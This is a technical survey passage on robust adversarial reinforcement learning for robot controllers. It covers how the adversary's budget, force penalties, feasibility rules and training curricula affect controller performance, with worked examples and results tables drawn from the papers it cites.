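A budget can be too large even when the task remains possible. Suppose a robot can take a short route with a reward of 10 or a long route with a reward of 7. On the short route, any push above 0.5 knocks the robot over and it gets no reward. Pushes have no effect on the long route.

| Budget | Worst case, short route | Worst case, long route | Best worst-case choice |
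|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 7 | Short |
| 0.6 | 0 | 7 | Long |

If real pushes never exceed 0.4, training with a budget of 0.6 lowers the robot's return by 3 on every trip. A designer who looked only at the training results would not notice the problem, because the policy achieves 7, the best return that any policy can guarantee against this adversary. A few tests at small budgets would not predict the loss either, because it appears in a single jump between 0.4 and 0.6. The return is constant for budgets from 0.1 to 0.4, and again from 0.6 to 2.

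A budget that is too small can lose more reward here. A controller trained with a budget of 0.4 takes the short route, and when it meets a push of 0.6 it earns 0 instead of the 7 it would have earned on the long route. This is a reason to prefer a larger budget only if such pushes are common enough. If they come on 1% of trips, the short route still earns 9.9 on average, and the long route has the higher average only if they come on more than 30% of trips. An adversary with a budget of 0.6 uses the large push whenever it would do harm, so the controller trains as if such pushes were certain.

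Schott and colleagues compared two methods on a small grid, where the robot has to reach a goal in one corner and some squares end the episode with a penalty. The first was value iteration, a standard method that calculates the best policy for a known model. The second was a robust version that assumes the worst model in an uncertainty set at every step. With a large uncertainty set, the robust policy avoided the path to the goal. A failure of learning can't explain this result, because the method calculates the policy directly, without a neural network or trial and error.

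It is less clear whether any policy could have reached the goal reliably against that adversary. If none could, the robust policy was right to stay away, given what it had to guard against. When every policy fails, the one with the best worst case is the one that loses the least reward, often by not attempting the task. A policy trained on an impossible task can therefore look too cautious.

### Good policies that training misses

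The most detailed study of this problem, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of adversary, one that changes what the controller observes. During training, the controllers received slightly wrong joint angles and speeds, but the adversary did not alter the robot's true state. In the paper's theory, the adversary may make only changes that would leave the best action unchanged. The policy that is best without an adversary is then also best against the strongest one, so robustness need not reduce return. If training against the adversary still produces a poor controller, the training is at fault.

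Training changes a network in small steps, each in a direction that seems to raise the return. It stalls at a stationary point, where no small change helps, even if a much better policy lies further away. Li and colleagues argue that strong adversaries create more of these points. A strong adversary does little harm to robust policies and a lot of harm to fragile ones, which creates regions of low return between the robust policies. Training that only moves toward higher return can't cross these regions, so the controller stays on the side where it started.

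Their smallest example has two states and two actions. In state 1, action 1 gives a reward of −0.45 and has a 30% chance of leading to state 2, while action 2 gives a reward of −0.1 but has only a 1% chance of leading there. State 2 gives a reward of 0.5 per step. In state 2, action 1 has an 80% chance of keeping the controller there, while action 2 almost always sends it back to state 1. The best policy takes action 1 in both states and has a value of 1.03, averaged over the two starting states. Always taking action 2 has a value of −0.65.

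Without an adversary, a controller that always takes action 2 can improve gradually. It first learns to take action 1 in state 2, which keeps it there longer and makes reaching state 2 worth the penalty. But if it starts to take action 1 only when it sees state 2, an adversary can show it each state in place of the other. The controller then takes the penalized action in state 1 and leaves state 2 as soon as it gets there.

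The controller could make the swap harmless by behaving the same way in both states. But with these rewards and probabilities, taking action 1 more often in both states lowers the value from −0.65 to about −0.94 before raising it to 1.03. "Always take action 2" is therefore a stationary point with the adversary but not without it. About a third of the starting policies ended up at this policy.

Li and colleagues then trained controllers for four simulated robots, with a cap on the change to each observation. They used a gradient search to find the most harmful changes instead of training a second policy. For each method, they trained 17 controllers and attacked the median one in six ways. Each cell below gives the return with no attack, followed by the return under the most damaging attack.

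| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | Weaker adversary | Weaker adversary and ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3675 / 1037 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4287 / 3473 | 4732 / 2699 |
| Half-cheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 3619 / 3337 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 3647 / 2659 | 5024 / 2825 |

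Training against the strongest adversary made the controllers much harder to disrupt, but reduced their return without attack by 32% to 72%. This loss occurred even though the cap rose gradually from zero over the first three-quarters of training.

The weaker adversary worked under the same cap but looked for the change that would most alter the controller's choice of action, rather than the one that would lower the return most. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. A change of action isn't always harmful, so this adversary does less damage. Li and colleagues call the method BARPO, short for bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization. The full version, in the last column, also includes ordinary training without an adversary.

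On all four robots, controllers trained against the weaker adversary did better than those trained against the strongest one, both without attack and under the worst attack, although the gain under attack was small on the hopper. Better policies therefore existed under the same cap, but training against the strongest adversary did not find them. The difference was largest on a simulated humanoid with 17 motors. Its return without attack was 551 after training against the strongest adversary, 6177 after training against the weaker one, and 5227 after ordinary training.

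The robot experiments don't prove that the controllers were stuck at stationary points, because a controller that was still improving slowly when training ended would also have a low return. Adding ordinary training to the strongest adversary did not solve the problem. On the half-cheetah, it brought the return without attack back to 4997 but left the worst return under attack at 1086, about a third of what BARPO achieved.

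BARPO also requires choosing a weight for adversarial training relative to ordinary training. On the half-cheetah, a weight of 0.1 gave a return of 5133 without attack and 749 under the worst attack, while a weight of 1 gave 3843 and 3436. The designer still has to decide how much return without attack to give up for robustness.

These results may not carry over to adversaries that apply forces. Li and colleagues point out that a controller can protect itself against false observations by responding similarly to similar states, but that this doesn't guarantee protection against changes in the physics, where the controller receives the true state and the disturbance comes after its decision. In the toy problem, the trap exists only because the adversary can swap the two states. The theory also relies on one policy being best both with and without the adversary. This may not be true when the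 adversary applies forces, as the two routes show, so a low return may reflect justified caution instead of failed training.

A force adversary can also spoil training simply by being too strong. Schott and colleagues note that the controller then loses the feedback it needs to improve. If the adversary knocks a hopper over within the first few steps whatever the controller does, every attempt gets about the same low return, so the returns don't show which attempt was better. Lee and Lee point out that the adversary can learn faster than the controller, so the disturbances may become too strong before the controller has learned the basic task.

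A designer can check for this failure by training one controller with the full budget and another with a smaller budget, then training a new full-budget adversary against each. If the smaller-budget controller does better, the full-budget controller has missed a better policy. The opposite result is less informative, since both controllers may have missed a better policy.

### Feasibility as a limit on the adversary

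A designer who lowers a cap until training works doesn't know which problem this solved. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, proposed a limit aimed specifically at impossible tasks. Their method, FARR, lets the adversary choose any conditions under which some policy could reach a required return.

Let $\theta$ be a setting that the adversary chooses for a whole episode, such as the location of an object or the pattern of the wind, and let $U(\pi, \theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that setting. With $\lambda$ for the required return, the feasible settings are

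$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda = \{\theta : \max_\pi U(\pi, \theta) \ge \lambda\}$$

The designer usually doesn't know which settings these are. FARR therefore leaves all of them open to the adversary but changes the score that the controller tries to raise and the adversary tries to lower:

$$U^\lambda(\pi, \theta) = \begin{cases} U(\pi, \theta) & \text{if } \theta \in \mathcal{F}^\lambda \\ C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

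The constant $C$ is larger than any return the controller could earn, so an infeasible setting is always worse for the adversary than a feasible one. Lanier and colleagues proved that, if at least one feasible setting exists, any equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary game with the infeasible settings removed.

The FARR paper illustrates the idea with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder and the right one is locked. The robot doesn't know where the bowl is and receives a penalty if it tries to fetch it and fails. In the ordinary game, the adversary can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, and at equilibrium the robot never tries. Under FARR, the adversary puts the bowl in the middle cabinet, and the robot always tries. Always trying is better if nobody will lock the bowl away in practice.

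The first FARR experiment shows that a good response to an impossible task can be strange. A robot stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and searches for a hidden goal. The reward is −1 for each step and −15 for stepping into lava, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 20 steps. The adversary may hide the goal in the lava. Without a feasibility rule, it always did so, and the controller learned to jump straight in because searching for a full episode returns −20 and jumping returns only −15. Domain randomization produced the same behavior because most of the possible goals were in the lava. With a required return of −10, FARR ruled out the goals in the lava, and the controller learned to search the platform.

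The other experiments used the half-cheetah, the hopper and the walker. At every step a random horizontal force of up to 100 pushed the robot's torso, and the adversary chose the shape of the force distribution. The shapes ranged from ones where most forces are close to zero to ones where nearly every force is close to 100 in the same direction. For each robot, Lanier and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and measured the controller's worst return over the feasible settings. Without a feasibility rule, the adversary chose settings that were too hard at all three values, and the controllers failed to learn. FARR's adversary chose settings inside the feasible region and along its edge, and the controllers trained with FARR had the best worst-case returns overall. Domain randomization also did well in some cases, such as the hopper with the highest $\lambda$.

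Finding out which settings are feasible takes a lot of computation. For every new setting, FARR trains a separate controller on that setting alone and uses that controller's return to estimate the best possible return. Each experiment with these robots ran for about 72 hours, even though the adversary had only two numbers to choose. The algorithm added settings at random and calculated how often to use each, rather than training the adversary in the usual sense. Applying the same test to an adversary that reacts to the robot's movements would require training a new controller against every version of the adversary.

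The estimate also can't distinguish an impossible setting from one that is hard to learn. If the separate controller fails to reach $\lambda$, FARR treats the setting as infeasible, even if a better algorithm or longer training would have succeeded. Reddi and colleagues' hand-picked forces had the same weakness. Episode length also matters, because a disturbance that a robot can survive for the 200 steps Lanier and colleagues used may still bring it down later, as with the cart.

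Removing impossible settings doesn't guarantee that training will succeed on the rest. When Lanier and colleagues trained the controller and the adversary together on the lava task, as RARL does in alternation, the two kept adapting to each other and did not converge, even with the feasibility rule. They otherwise used an algorithm that keeps a growing collection of controllers and settings and repeatedly calculates an equilibrium among them.

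The main objection to FARR is that $\lambda$ is itself a free parameter. Lanier and colleagues say it should ideally come from the requirements of the task, such as the lowest average return that a perfect controller would earn in any of the conditions it will meet. If nothing is known about those conditions, they suggest setting the adversary's limits by hand when there are only a few, and argue that searching for one value of $\lambda$ may be easier than tuning many limits. A required return is also often easier to interpret than a force limit. A warehouse manager may know how many deliveries a robot has to make without knowing how hard people will bump into it.

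The choice of $\lambda$ also determines whether FARR reduces excessive caution. In the two-route example, the long route gives a return of 7 however hard the adversary pushes. If $\lambda$ is 7 or less, every push is feasible, and the controller still takes the long route. If $\lambda$ is 8, pushes above 0.5 become infeasible, and the controller takes the short route. But 8 is a sensible choice only if real pushes stay below 0.5, and a designer who knew that could have capped the adversary's pushes at 0.5 directly. Schott and colleagues have since replaced the fixed threshold with a relative one. The adversary must leave the controller able to obtain a certain share of the return that the adversary could destroy, and the designer has to choose that share.

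## Charging the adversary for force instead of capping it

Under a cap, the adversary incurs no penalty for any force up to the limit. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty for force from the adversary's score, the adversary pushes hard only where the damage outweighs the penalty. Because the penalty applies at every step, it also discourages long pushes, which a cap on size does not.

The penalty is usually proportional to the square of the force, which favors long, gentle pushes over short, hard ones. A push of 10 for one step incurs the same penalty as a push of 1 for a hundred steps, although the long push delivers ten times as much total force.

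### Limiting the harm per unit of force

The idea comes from H-infinity control, which control theorists developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. (The name refers to the space of functions in which they solved the problem.) Let $z_t$ list the quantities that the controller should keep small at step $t$, such as the distance from a target and the motor effort, and let $w_t$ be the disturbance. If the system starts at rest, its squared gain is

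$$\|T\|_\infty^2 = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t |z_t|^2}{\sum_t |w_t|^2}$$

Engineers call the two sums energies. A squared gain of 4 means that no disturbance, large or small, can cause errors with more than four times its energy.

Suppose the designer wants a squared gain of at most $\gamma^2$. Multiplying out the fraction turns this into a condition on a difference, which must be zero or less for every disturbance. The controller can aim for that by playing a game against the worst one:

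$$\min_{\text{controller}}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_t \left(|z_t|^2 - \gamma^2 |w_t|^2\right)$$

This game penalizes the adversary by $\gamma^2$ for each unit of squared force. A low penalty makes the adversary stronger and, if a solution exists, the controller more robust. As the penalty rises, the adversary applies less force and the game approaches ordinary control.

The penalty coefficient on force, $\gamma^2$, also has a physical meaning. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a result from Morimoto and Doya, who brought H-infinity ideas into reinforcement learning in 2005. A system with a gain below $\gamma$ stays stable under any disturbance that reacts to the system's output with a gain below $1/\gamma$. Errors in the simulated physics often act like such a disturbance, because the force they produce depends on how the robot is moving. If this force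 is known to be at most half the size of the output, any $\gamma$ below 2 is small enough, which means a penalty coefficient below 4.

### The price of a single push

One step is enough to show how the adversary responds to a price. Suppose the controller's command would leave a cart at a distance $y$ from its target, and the adversary then moves it by a further $w$. The final position costs the controller $p$ per unit of squared distance. The adversary maximizes

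$$p\,(y + w)^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p(y+w) = \gamma^2 w$, so the best push is

$$w = \frac{p\,y}{\gamma^2 - p}$$

This is a maximum only if $\gamma^2$ is greater than $p$. With $p = 1$, the results at three prices are:

| Price $\gamma^2$ | Best push | Cost to the controller | Charge to the adversary | Adversary's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25$y$ | 1.56$y^2$ | 0.31$y^2$ | 1.25$y^2$ |
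| 2 | $y$ | 4$y^2$ | 2$y^2$ | 2$y^2$ |
| 1.1 | 10$y$ | 121$y^2$ | 110$y^2$ | 11$y^2$ |

When the penalty weight on force is 1 or less and the cart is off target, the adversary can always score more by pushing harder, so nothing limits its force. Above 1, the best push grows rapidly as the weight approaches 1. Lowering the weight from 5 to 2 makes the best push four times as large, and lowering it from 2 to 1.1 increases it by a further factor of ten.

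The threshold depends on $p$, so it also depends on how the designer scales the reward. A force penalty coefficient of 2 is safe when $p$ is 1. If the designer doubles the reward scale, $p$ becomes 2, and the same coefficient no longer restrains the adversary. Rescaling the reward would not affect a force cap.

An adversary penalized for force also distributes its force differently from a capped one. Its push is proportional to $y$, so it is weak when the cart is close to the target and strongest when the cart is already far away. The push has no upper limit, so far from the target it may exceed what the motors can resist.

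For linear problems, a penalty on the disturbance can also be used to solve a problem that caps its total energy. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) limits the adversary's squared disturbance to an average of $\varepsilon$ per step, so the adversary can push less on some steps and harder on others. The paper approaches this problem through a version that penalizes the squared disturbance instead. In the single-push example with $y = 1$, capping $w^2$ at 0.0625 produces a push of 0.25, the same as a penalty coefficient of 5. But if $y$ doubles, the penalized adversary pushes twice as hard, while the capped adversary's push stays at 0.25.

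### Why alternating training can fail in simple problems

Over many steps, $p$ has to include all the later costs of being off target, and these include the harm from the adversary's later pushes. A price that looks safe for one step may therefore be too low for a long episode. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in linear-quadratic problems, where the state changes linearly and the costs are squares. One of their examples has a single number $x$ as its state (the sign of $w$ is reversed here for convenience):

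$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t + 0.15w_t$$

The controller chooses $u_t$ to hold $x$ at zero. The adversary chooses $w_t$ to raise the total of $x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2$. Moving the state by one unit takes a $w$ of 1/0.15, which subtracts $2.0736/0.15^2 = 92.16$ from that total.

Suppose the controller starts with the rule $u = 4.6x$, which shrinks $x$ by 37% at every step when there is no adversary. With one step left to count, the controller's loss per unit of $x^2$ is $1 + 4.6^2 = 22.16$. If we work backwards and let the adversary make its best push each time, this figure rises to 33.7 with two steps left, then to 43.3, 54.6, 75.2 and 184.6. The last figure is above 92.16, so an adversary with six steps still to come has no best push, because it gains more the harder it pushes. When Zhang, Hu and Başar trained the adversary against this fixed controller, the system became unstable.

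A better starting rule doesn't solve the problem by itself. Against $u = 6.6x$, the adversary does have a best reply, a force about 2.56 times the size of $x$. Zhang, Hu and Başar let the adversary learn this reply, then froze the adversary and trained the controller, as RARL does. This time the controller's updates led towards instability.

The cause is the penalty on the adversary's force. The game is zero-sum, so this penalty counts as a gain for the controller. The frozen adversary incurs a penalty of about $13.6x^2$ at each step, while the controller's penalty for being off target is only $x^2$. Holding $x$ constant instead of bringing it to zero takes a command of about $2.92x$, which adds a penalty of about $8.6x^2$. The controller therefore gains about $4x^2$ for every step it stays off target, and its total gain has no limit. An adversary that was still learning would stop pushing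 this way. This particular failure can't happen under a cap, because the adversary's force isn't penalized.

The repair that Zhang, Hu and Başar prove correct requires a starting controller whose gain is already below the level set by the penalty on the adversary's force, which keeps the adversary's best score finite. In the example, any rule $u = kx$ with $k$ between about 3.8 and 8.2 is stable without an adversary, but the gain is low enough only when $k$ is between about 4.95 and 6.66. The equilibrium is at $k$ of about 5.5. If the starting controller's gain is too high, the designer can calculate it and adjust the controller in small steps until the gain is low enough.

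The other part is the update rule, under which the adversary trains to its best reply after each small update to the controller. With a small enough step size, every controller along the way passes the gain test, and the process converges to the equilibrium. The proof covers only this version with full replies. In simulations from a good starting point, alternating single updates also worked, as did updating both sides at once. Making several adversary updates per controller update failed in some cases, even from a good start.

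RARL meets neither condition, because it starts from random weights and alternates blocks of updates. Training the controller alone at first would help, but the rule $u = 4.6x$ shows that a controller can be stable without an adversary and still be a bad place to start. These results are for linear systems with exact gradients and an adversary penalized for force. They suggest that training a walking robot against an adversary with capped force could fail, but they don't prove that it will.

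### Adding the idea to neural networks

Several methods apply a version of this penalty on the adversary's force to robots and neural networks. None has a proof that its trained controller meets a bound on gain, although some start from theorems that would guarantee such a bound under conditions the training doesn't enforce.

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, start from a way of checking the gain one step at a time. They use a function $F(s)$, which is never negative and works like a store of energy in state $s$. The store may grow only by what the disturbance supplies, minus what comes out as a signal $r$:

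$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda^2 \|w\| - \|r\|\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. When summed over an episode, the changes in $F$ cancel except for its first and last values, so the total of $\|r\|$ is at most $\lambda^2$ times the total disturbance, plus a constant that depends on the starting state. This limits the harm per unit of disturbance, as in H-infinity control, although the paper's formula uses the size of the disturbance rather than its square.

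The DICARL method penalizes both the controller and the adversary for breaking the inequality. More force from the adversary makes the right-hand side larger and the inequality easier to satisfy, so the adversary can avoid the penalty either by doing less harm or by using more force to do the same harm. The penalty therefore depends on how much harm the adversary does relative to the force it uses, not on force alone.

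The theorem does not carry over to the trained networks. It requires $F$ to be non-negative, but DICARL trains its $F$ network to predict the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average and is often negative. The theorem also guarantees that the signal $r$ stays small. That makes sense if $r$ measures error, but in the experiments $r$ is the reward, which is high when the robot does well.

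DICARL nevertheless did well in tests. Zhai and colleagues changed the masses of two body parts, each to ten values between 0.1 and 1.9 times normal, and counted how many of the 100 combinations a controller could handle with a failure rate below 2%. They averaged the counts over seven training runs.

| Task | RARL | Domain randomization | DICARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 72.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
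| Double pendulum | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 82.5 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

DICARL beat domain randomization on three of the four tasks, even though domain randomization trained on the test masses. Zhai and colleagues also kept a force cap alongside the penalty, and they varied it from 1.3 to 5.8. On both pendulums, RARL's controllers quickly got worse once the cap passed a certain level, while DICARL could use stronger adversaries. On the half-cheetah the cap made little difference to either method, and on the hopper both methods' results varied with no clear trend. The penalty therefore made the choice of cap matter less on the pendulums, where strong adversaries did the most damage.

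The adversary can also pay for something other than force. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, charge it for making the task too hard for everyone. They train an extra controller, the oracle, in whatever conditions the adversary currently creates. With $R$ for the controller's return and $V^*$ for the best return possible in those conditions, which the oracle estimates, the adversary maximizes

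$$-\alpha R + (1-\alpha)V^*$$

Suppose the best possible return is 100 in one setting, where the controller gets 60, and 0 in a second setting, where no controller can get any return. With $\alpha = 1$, the game is the usual zero-sum one, and the adversary chooses the second setting because it scores 0 there and −60 in the first. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary scores −30 + 50 = 20 in the first setting and 0 in the second, so it chooses the first, where the controller can still improve. The method has the same aim as FARR but doesn't use a required return, although it too can treat a hard setting as impossible.

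In a simulated highway task, the controller had to merge from a ramp while the adversary set how aggressively another car drove. The zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane after about 20 iterations, and from then on the controller only drove to the end of the ramp. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the controller learned to enter the middle lane and then immediately move to the left lane, out of the other car's way.

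The value of $\alpha$ still matters. In a lunar-landing task where the adversary delayed the controller's commands by up to 10 steps, controllers trained with 0.4 and 0.5 were robust to different delays. Those trained with 0.6 and 1 were too cautious, and those trained with 0 weren't robust. Huang and colleagues also tried a rule that automatically picks $\alpha$ at each update so that the adversary improves on both parts of its objective. This rule did about as well as the best fixed values.

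In the "Stackelberg game" of the title, one player moves first and the other replies. When the controller updates, it accounts for how the adversary's best reply will change, which RARL's alternating updates ignore. With the same objective and $\alpha = 0.5$, this made training steadier than two simpler update rules. The update provably converges to a local solution under certain smoothness conditions, but this guarantee covers only the learning process and doesn't limit the harm a disturbance can do to the finished controller. The update also needs second derivatives, which require computation that grows with the square of the number of network weights.

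Long and colleagues come closer to the original priced game. They trained a four-legged robot against a network that chooses a three-dimensional force. The cost $C_t$ is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot gets for following commands and staying upright. With $I_t$ for the intensity of the force, the adversary maximizes the discounted total of

$$C_t - \eta I_t$$

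where $\eta$ is the price. The controller maximizes its full reward, with a constraint that keeps the cost below $\eta I_t$ on average. The constraint is looser when the robot is moving to a better state and tighter when it is moving to a worse one, so a robot that is recovering from a push can exceed the limit for a while.

Long and colleagues prove that if this condition holds in every state the robot visits, its average cost is at most $\eta$ times the average force. Training enforces the condition only on average over the sampled states, so the theorem doesn't cover the finished controller. After each round, the algorithm also updates $\eta$, adding 90% of its old value to 10% of the newly measured ratio of total cost to total force. If the controller gets worse, the measured ratio rises and the condition becomes easier to meet. A designer therefore can't choose a gain in advance and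 train until the controller achieves it.

In the experiments, a controller trained against an adversary without the constraint failed immediately on all three types of terrain, even under random forces. Long and colleagues also froze the finished controllers and trained a new adversary against each for 500 rounds. The controllers trained with random forces, or without the constraint, failed at the new adversary's first attack. The one trained with the full method withstood many attacks, especially on slopes and uneven blocks. But the new adversaries came from the same training process that this controller had faced. The paper also compares only one finished controller per method, so differences between training runs could account for some of the gap. The method also kept a hard cap of 100 newtons on the force, which Long and colleagues set with the robot's capability in mind.

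### Making the ratio itself the objective

Lee and Lee remove the price as a separate number. In their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), the controller minimizes and the adversary maximizes

$$J = \frac{J_1}{J_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\right]}$$

Here $c$ is the cost at each step, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, $\ln J_1 - \ln J_2$. With $\theta$ for the controller's weights and $\phi$ for the adversary's, the two gradients are

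$$\nabla_\theta = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_1}{J_1}, \qquad \nabla_\phi = \frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}$$

Multiplying the adversary's gradient by $J_1$ gives $\nabla_\phi J_1 - (J_1/J_2)\nabla_\phi J_2$. This is the gradient of $J_1$ minus a penalty on squared force, with the penalty weight held at $J_1/J_2$, the current cost per unit of squared force. CoDRA therefore sets the penalty weight in much the same way as Long and colleagues do, except that it recalculates the ratio at every update.

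The controller's gradient is the ordinary one divided by $J_1$. It leaves out the controller's influence on $J_2$, although the adversary's force depends on the state, which the controller helps determine. This omission is useful because it removes the controller's incentive to make the adversary use force, and that incentive made the linear example unstable.

If the cost is positive even without a disturbance, the adversary can raise the ratio without limit by pushing more and more weakly. Suppose that $J_1 = 1 + 3v$ and $J_2 = v$, where $v$ is the total squared force. The ratio is then $3 + 1/v$, which is 4 when $v$ is 1 and 103 when $v$ is 0.01. H-infinity theory avoids this problem by starting the system at rest, where no disturbance means no error. Lee and Lee's pendulums start slightly off balance, so their cost is never exactly zero.

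The bounds on the adversary's force, ±2.5 on the single pendulum and ±5 on the double one, can't prevent this, since they only stop the force from growing. The safeguard is an offset that Lee and Lee describe as a measure for numerical stability. The algorithm adds 1 to each of the two denominators in the adversary's gradient, which changes the objective, in effect, to

$$\frac{J_1 + 1}{J_2 + 1}$$

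In the example this equals $(2 + 3v)/(1 + v)$, which is 2 with no force and rises towards 3 as the force grows, so the adversary does best by pushing as hard as the force bound allows. If a unit of squared force added only 1.5 to the cost instead of 3, the ratio would fall from 2 towards 1.5, and the adversary would again do best by not pushing. The result also depends on the baseline cost. Adding a constant to every cost makes no difference to an ordinary controller in episodes of fixed length, but here it can make zero force the adversary's best choice.

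The published results suggest that this matters in practice. On the double pendulum, the finished CoDRA controllers had an average cost of 0.08 with no force and 0.62 under a constant force of 2. The discounted sum of that force squared over a 200-step episode is about 346, so the objective with the offset is about 1.08 for no force and 0.005 for the constant force. These figures are only a rough guide, because the algorithm averages over stored states instead of whole episodes and a learned adversary can time its pushes better than a constant force. But they suggest that the adversary gains little by pushing hard once the controller is good. It may have most of its effect earlier in training, when a small push can still knock the pendulum over. Even if the adversary's force faded to zero, some disturbance would remain in training, because the algorithm adds random exploration noise to the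 adversary's output. The price rule of Long and colleagues has a similar weakness, since weaker forces raise the measured ratio, which raises the price and weakens the forces further.

CoDRA nonetheless performed best on the double pendulum among the seven methods that Lee and Lee compared. The table gives the average costs from their steady-force test.

| Force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
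| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

CoDRA's lead almost disappeared at a force of 6, which is outside the range that the adversary could use in training. Its controllers fell in 78% of episodes at that force, compared with 8% at a force of 4. CoDRA's controllers had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of altered masses. The exception was a heavy upper link on a light lower one, where their cost was 6.17 and the takeover version of Tessler's method had a cost of 1.65.

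CoDRA did not help on the single pendulum. Its cost was 1.91 with no force and 34.14 at a force of 6. Both were higher than after ordinary training, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Lee and Lee suggest that regulating the adversary helps most where an unregulated one could cause a fall that ends the episode, which happens only on the double pendulum. They leave a formal guarantee for the ratio to future work.

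The comparison with RARL doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. CoDRA updated both networks at every step, whereas RARL trained them in alternating blocks of 10 episodes, and the linear examples show that the order of updates can determine whether training works. Running RARL's objective with CoDRA's update schedule would show how much of the improvement comes from the ratio.

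## Raising the cap during training

An untrained controller can't keep a simulated hopper upright even when nothing pushes it, so an overly strong adversary does the most damage to learning at the start of training. Zhai and colleagues add that when a robot is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller, so the adversary tends to improve faster than the controller. A schedule starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it as training proceeds.

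Rare rewards make the problem worse. In one cart-pole task, the pole starts out hanging down, and the controller earns a reward only while it holds the pole nearly upright. An untrained controller must reach that position by luck before it can learn anything, and even a mild adversary can prevent this. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, methods that used the adversary's full strength from the start did particularly badly on this task.

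A schedule can help training find a good policy, but it can't make an impossible task solvable, and the designer still has to choose the final cap. A schedule also doesn't always prevent a strong adversary from harming training. Li and colleagues' strongest adversary did so even though its cap rose gradually.

### Ramps that follow the clock

The simplest schedule depends only on how much training has taken place. If $n$ is the current iteration, the cap is

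$$f_n = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le n_0 \\ f_{\max}\,\dfrac{n-n_0}{n_1-n_0} & n_0 < n < n_1 \\ f_{\max} & n \ge n_1 \end{cases}$$

Sheng, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proposed gradually raising the adversary's strength in *Curriculum Adversarial Training for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a method usually called CAT. Reddi and colleagues implemented it with 200 training iterations, $n_0 = 40$ and $n_1 = 160$. The controller therefore trains without disturbances for the first 20% of the run. The cap on the adversary's force reaches half its maximum at iteration 100 and stays at the maximum for the last 20%. Averaged over the whole run, the cap is half its final value.

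The cap can also rise in steps. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), which trains drones to avoid each other, keeps the adversary's strength constant for a set number of episodes and then raises it by a fixed increment. To limit how much each increase disrupts learning, the method trains the controller's value network to keep the distribution of its errors in predicting future return close to that of the previous stage.

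A clock ramp is easy to program and always reaches the full cap, but it requires the designer to predict how fast the controller will learn. Suppose a hopper needs 30 iterations to learn to stand in one training run and 90 in another with different random starting weights. Under CAT's schedule, the first controller can stand before the pushes begin, but the second faces 42% of the maximum force by iteration 90 and might never learn to stand. Reddi and colleagues chose their 20% and 80% points partly from earlier experiments with hand-made schedules, so the timing was itself tuned.

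Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, train against an adversary that corrupts observations, and they raise its budget in stages. They train several controllers at each stage and start the next stage from the best of them, which reduces the dependence on any single run. They also skip stages when they can. The additional runs require more computation.

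### Ramps that depend on performance

A performance gate raises the cap only while the controller's return stays above a threshold. Reddi and colleagues built a method of this kind, Force-Curriculum, to compare with their main proposal. It draws caps from a probability distribution, so the controller practises against a mixture of weaker and stronger adversaries. The method uses a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, and at first nearly all the caps are close to zero.

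Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws several caps from the distribution.
2. For each cap $f$, the adversary trains while the controller's weights stay fixed. If the adversary's network outputs a force component larger than $f$ in either direction, the simulator reduces it to $f$.
3. The controller trains with the same caps while the adversary's weights stay fixed. Both networks receive the current cap as an input.
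4. The algorithm moves the distribution toward its target, where the adversary can use its full strength.

The last step solves a small optimization problem. Let $p$ be the current distribution, $p'$ the new one and $p^*$ the target. The algorithm chooses $p'$ to

$$\text{minimize } D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p'}[J] \ge \xi, \quad D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) \le \epsilon$$

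where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $J$ is the controller's return and $\xi$ is the threshold. The first condition is the gate. The second keeps each move small, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.5.
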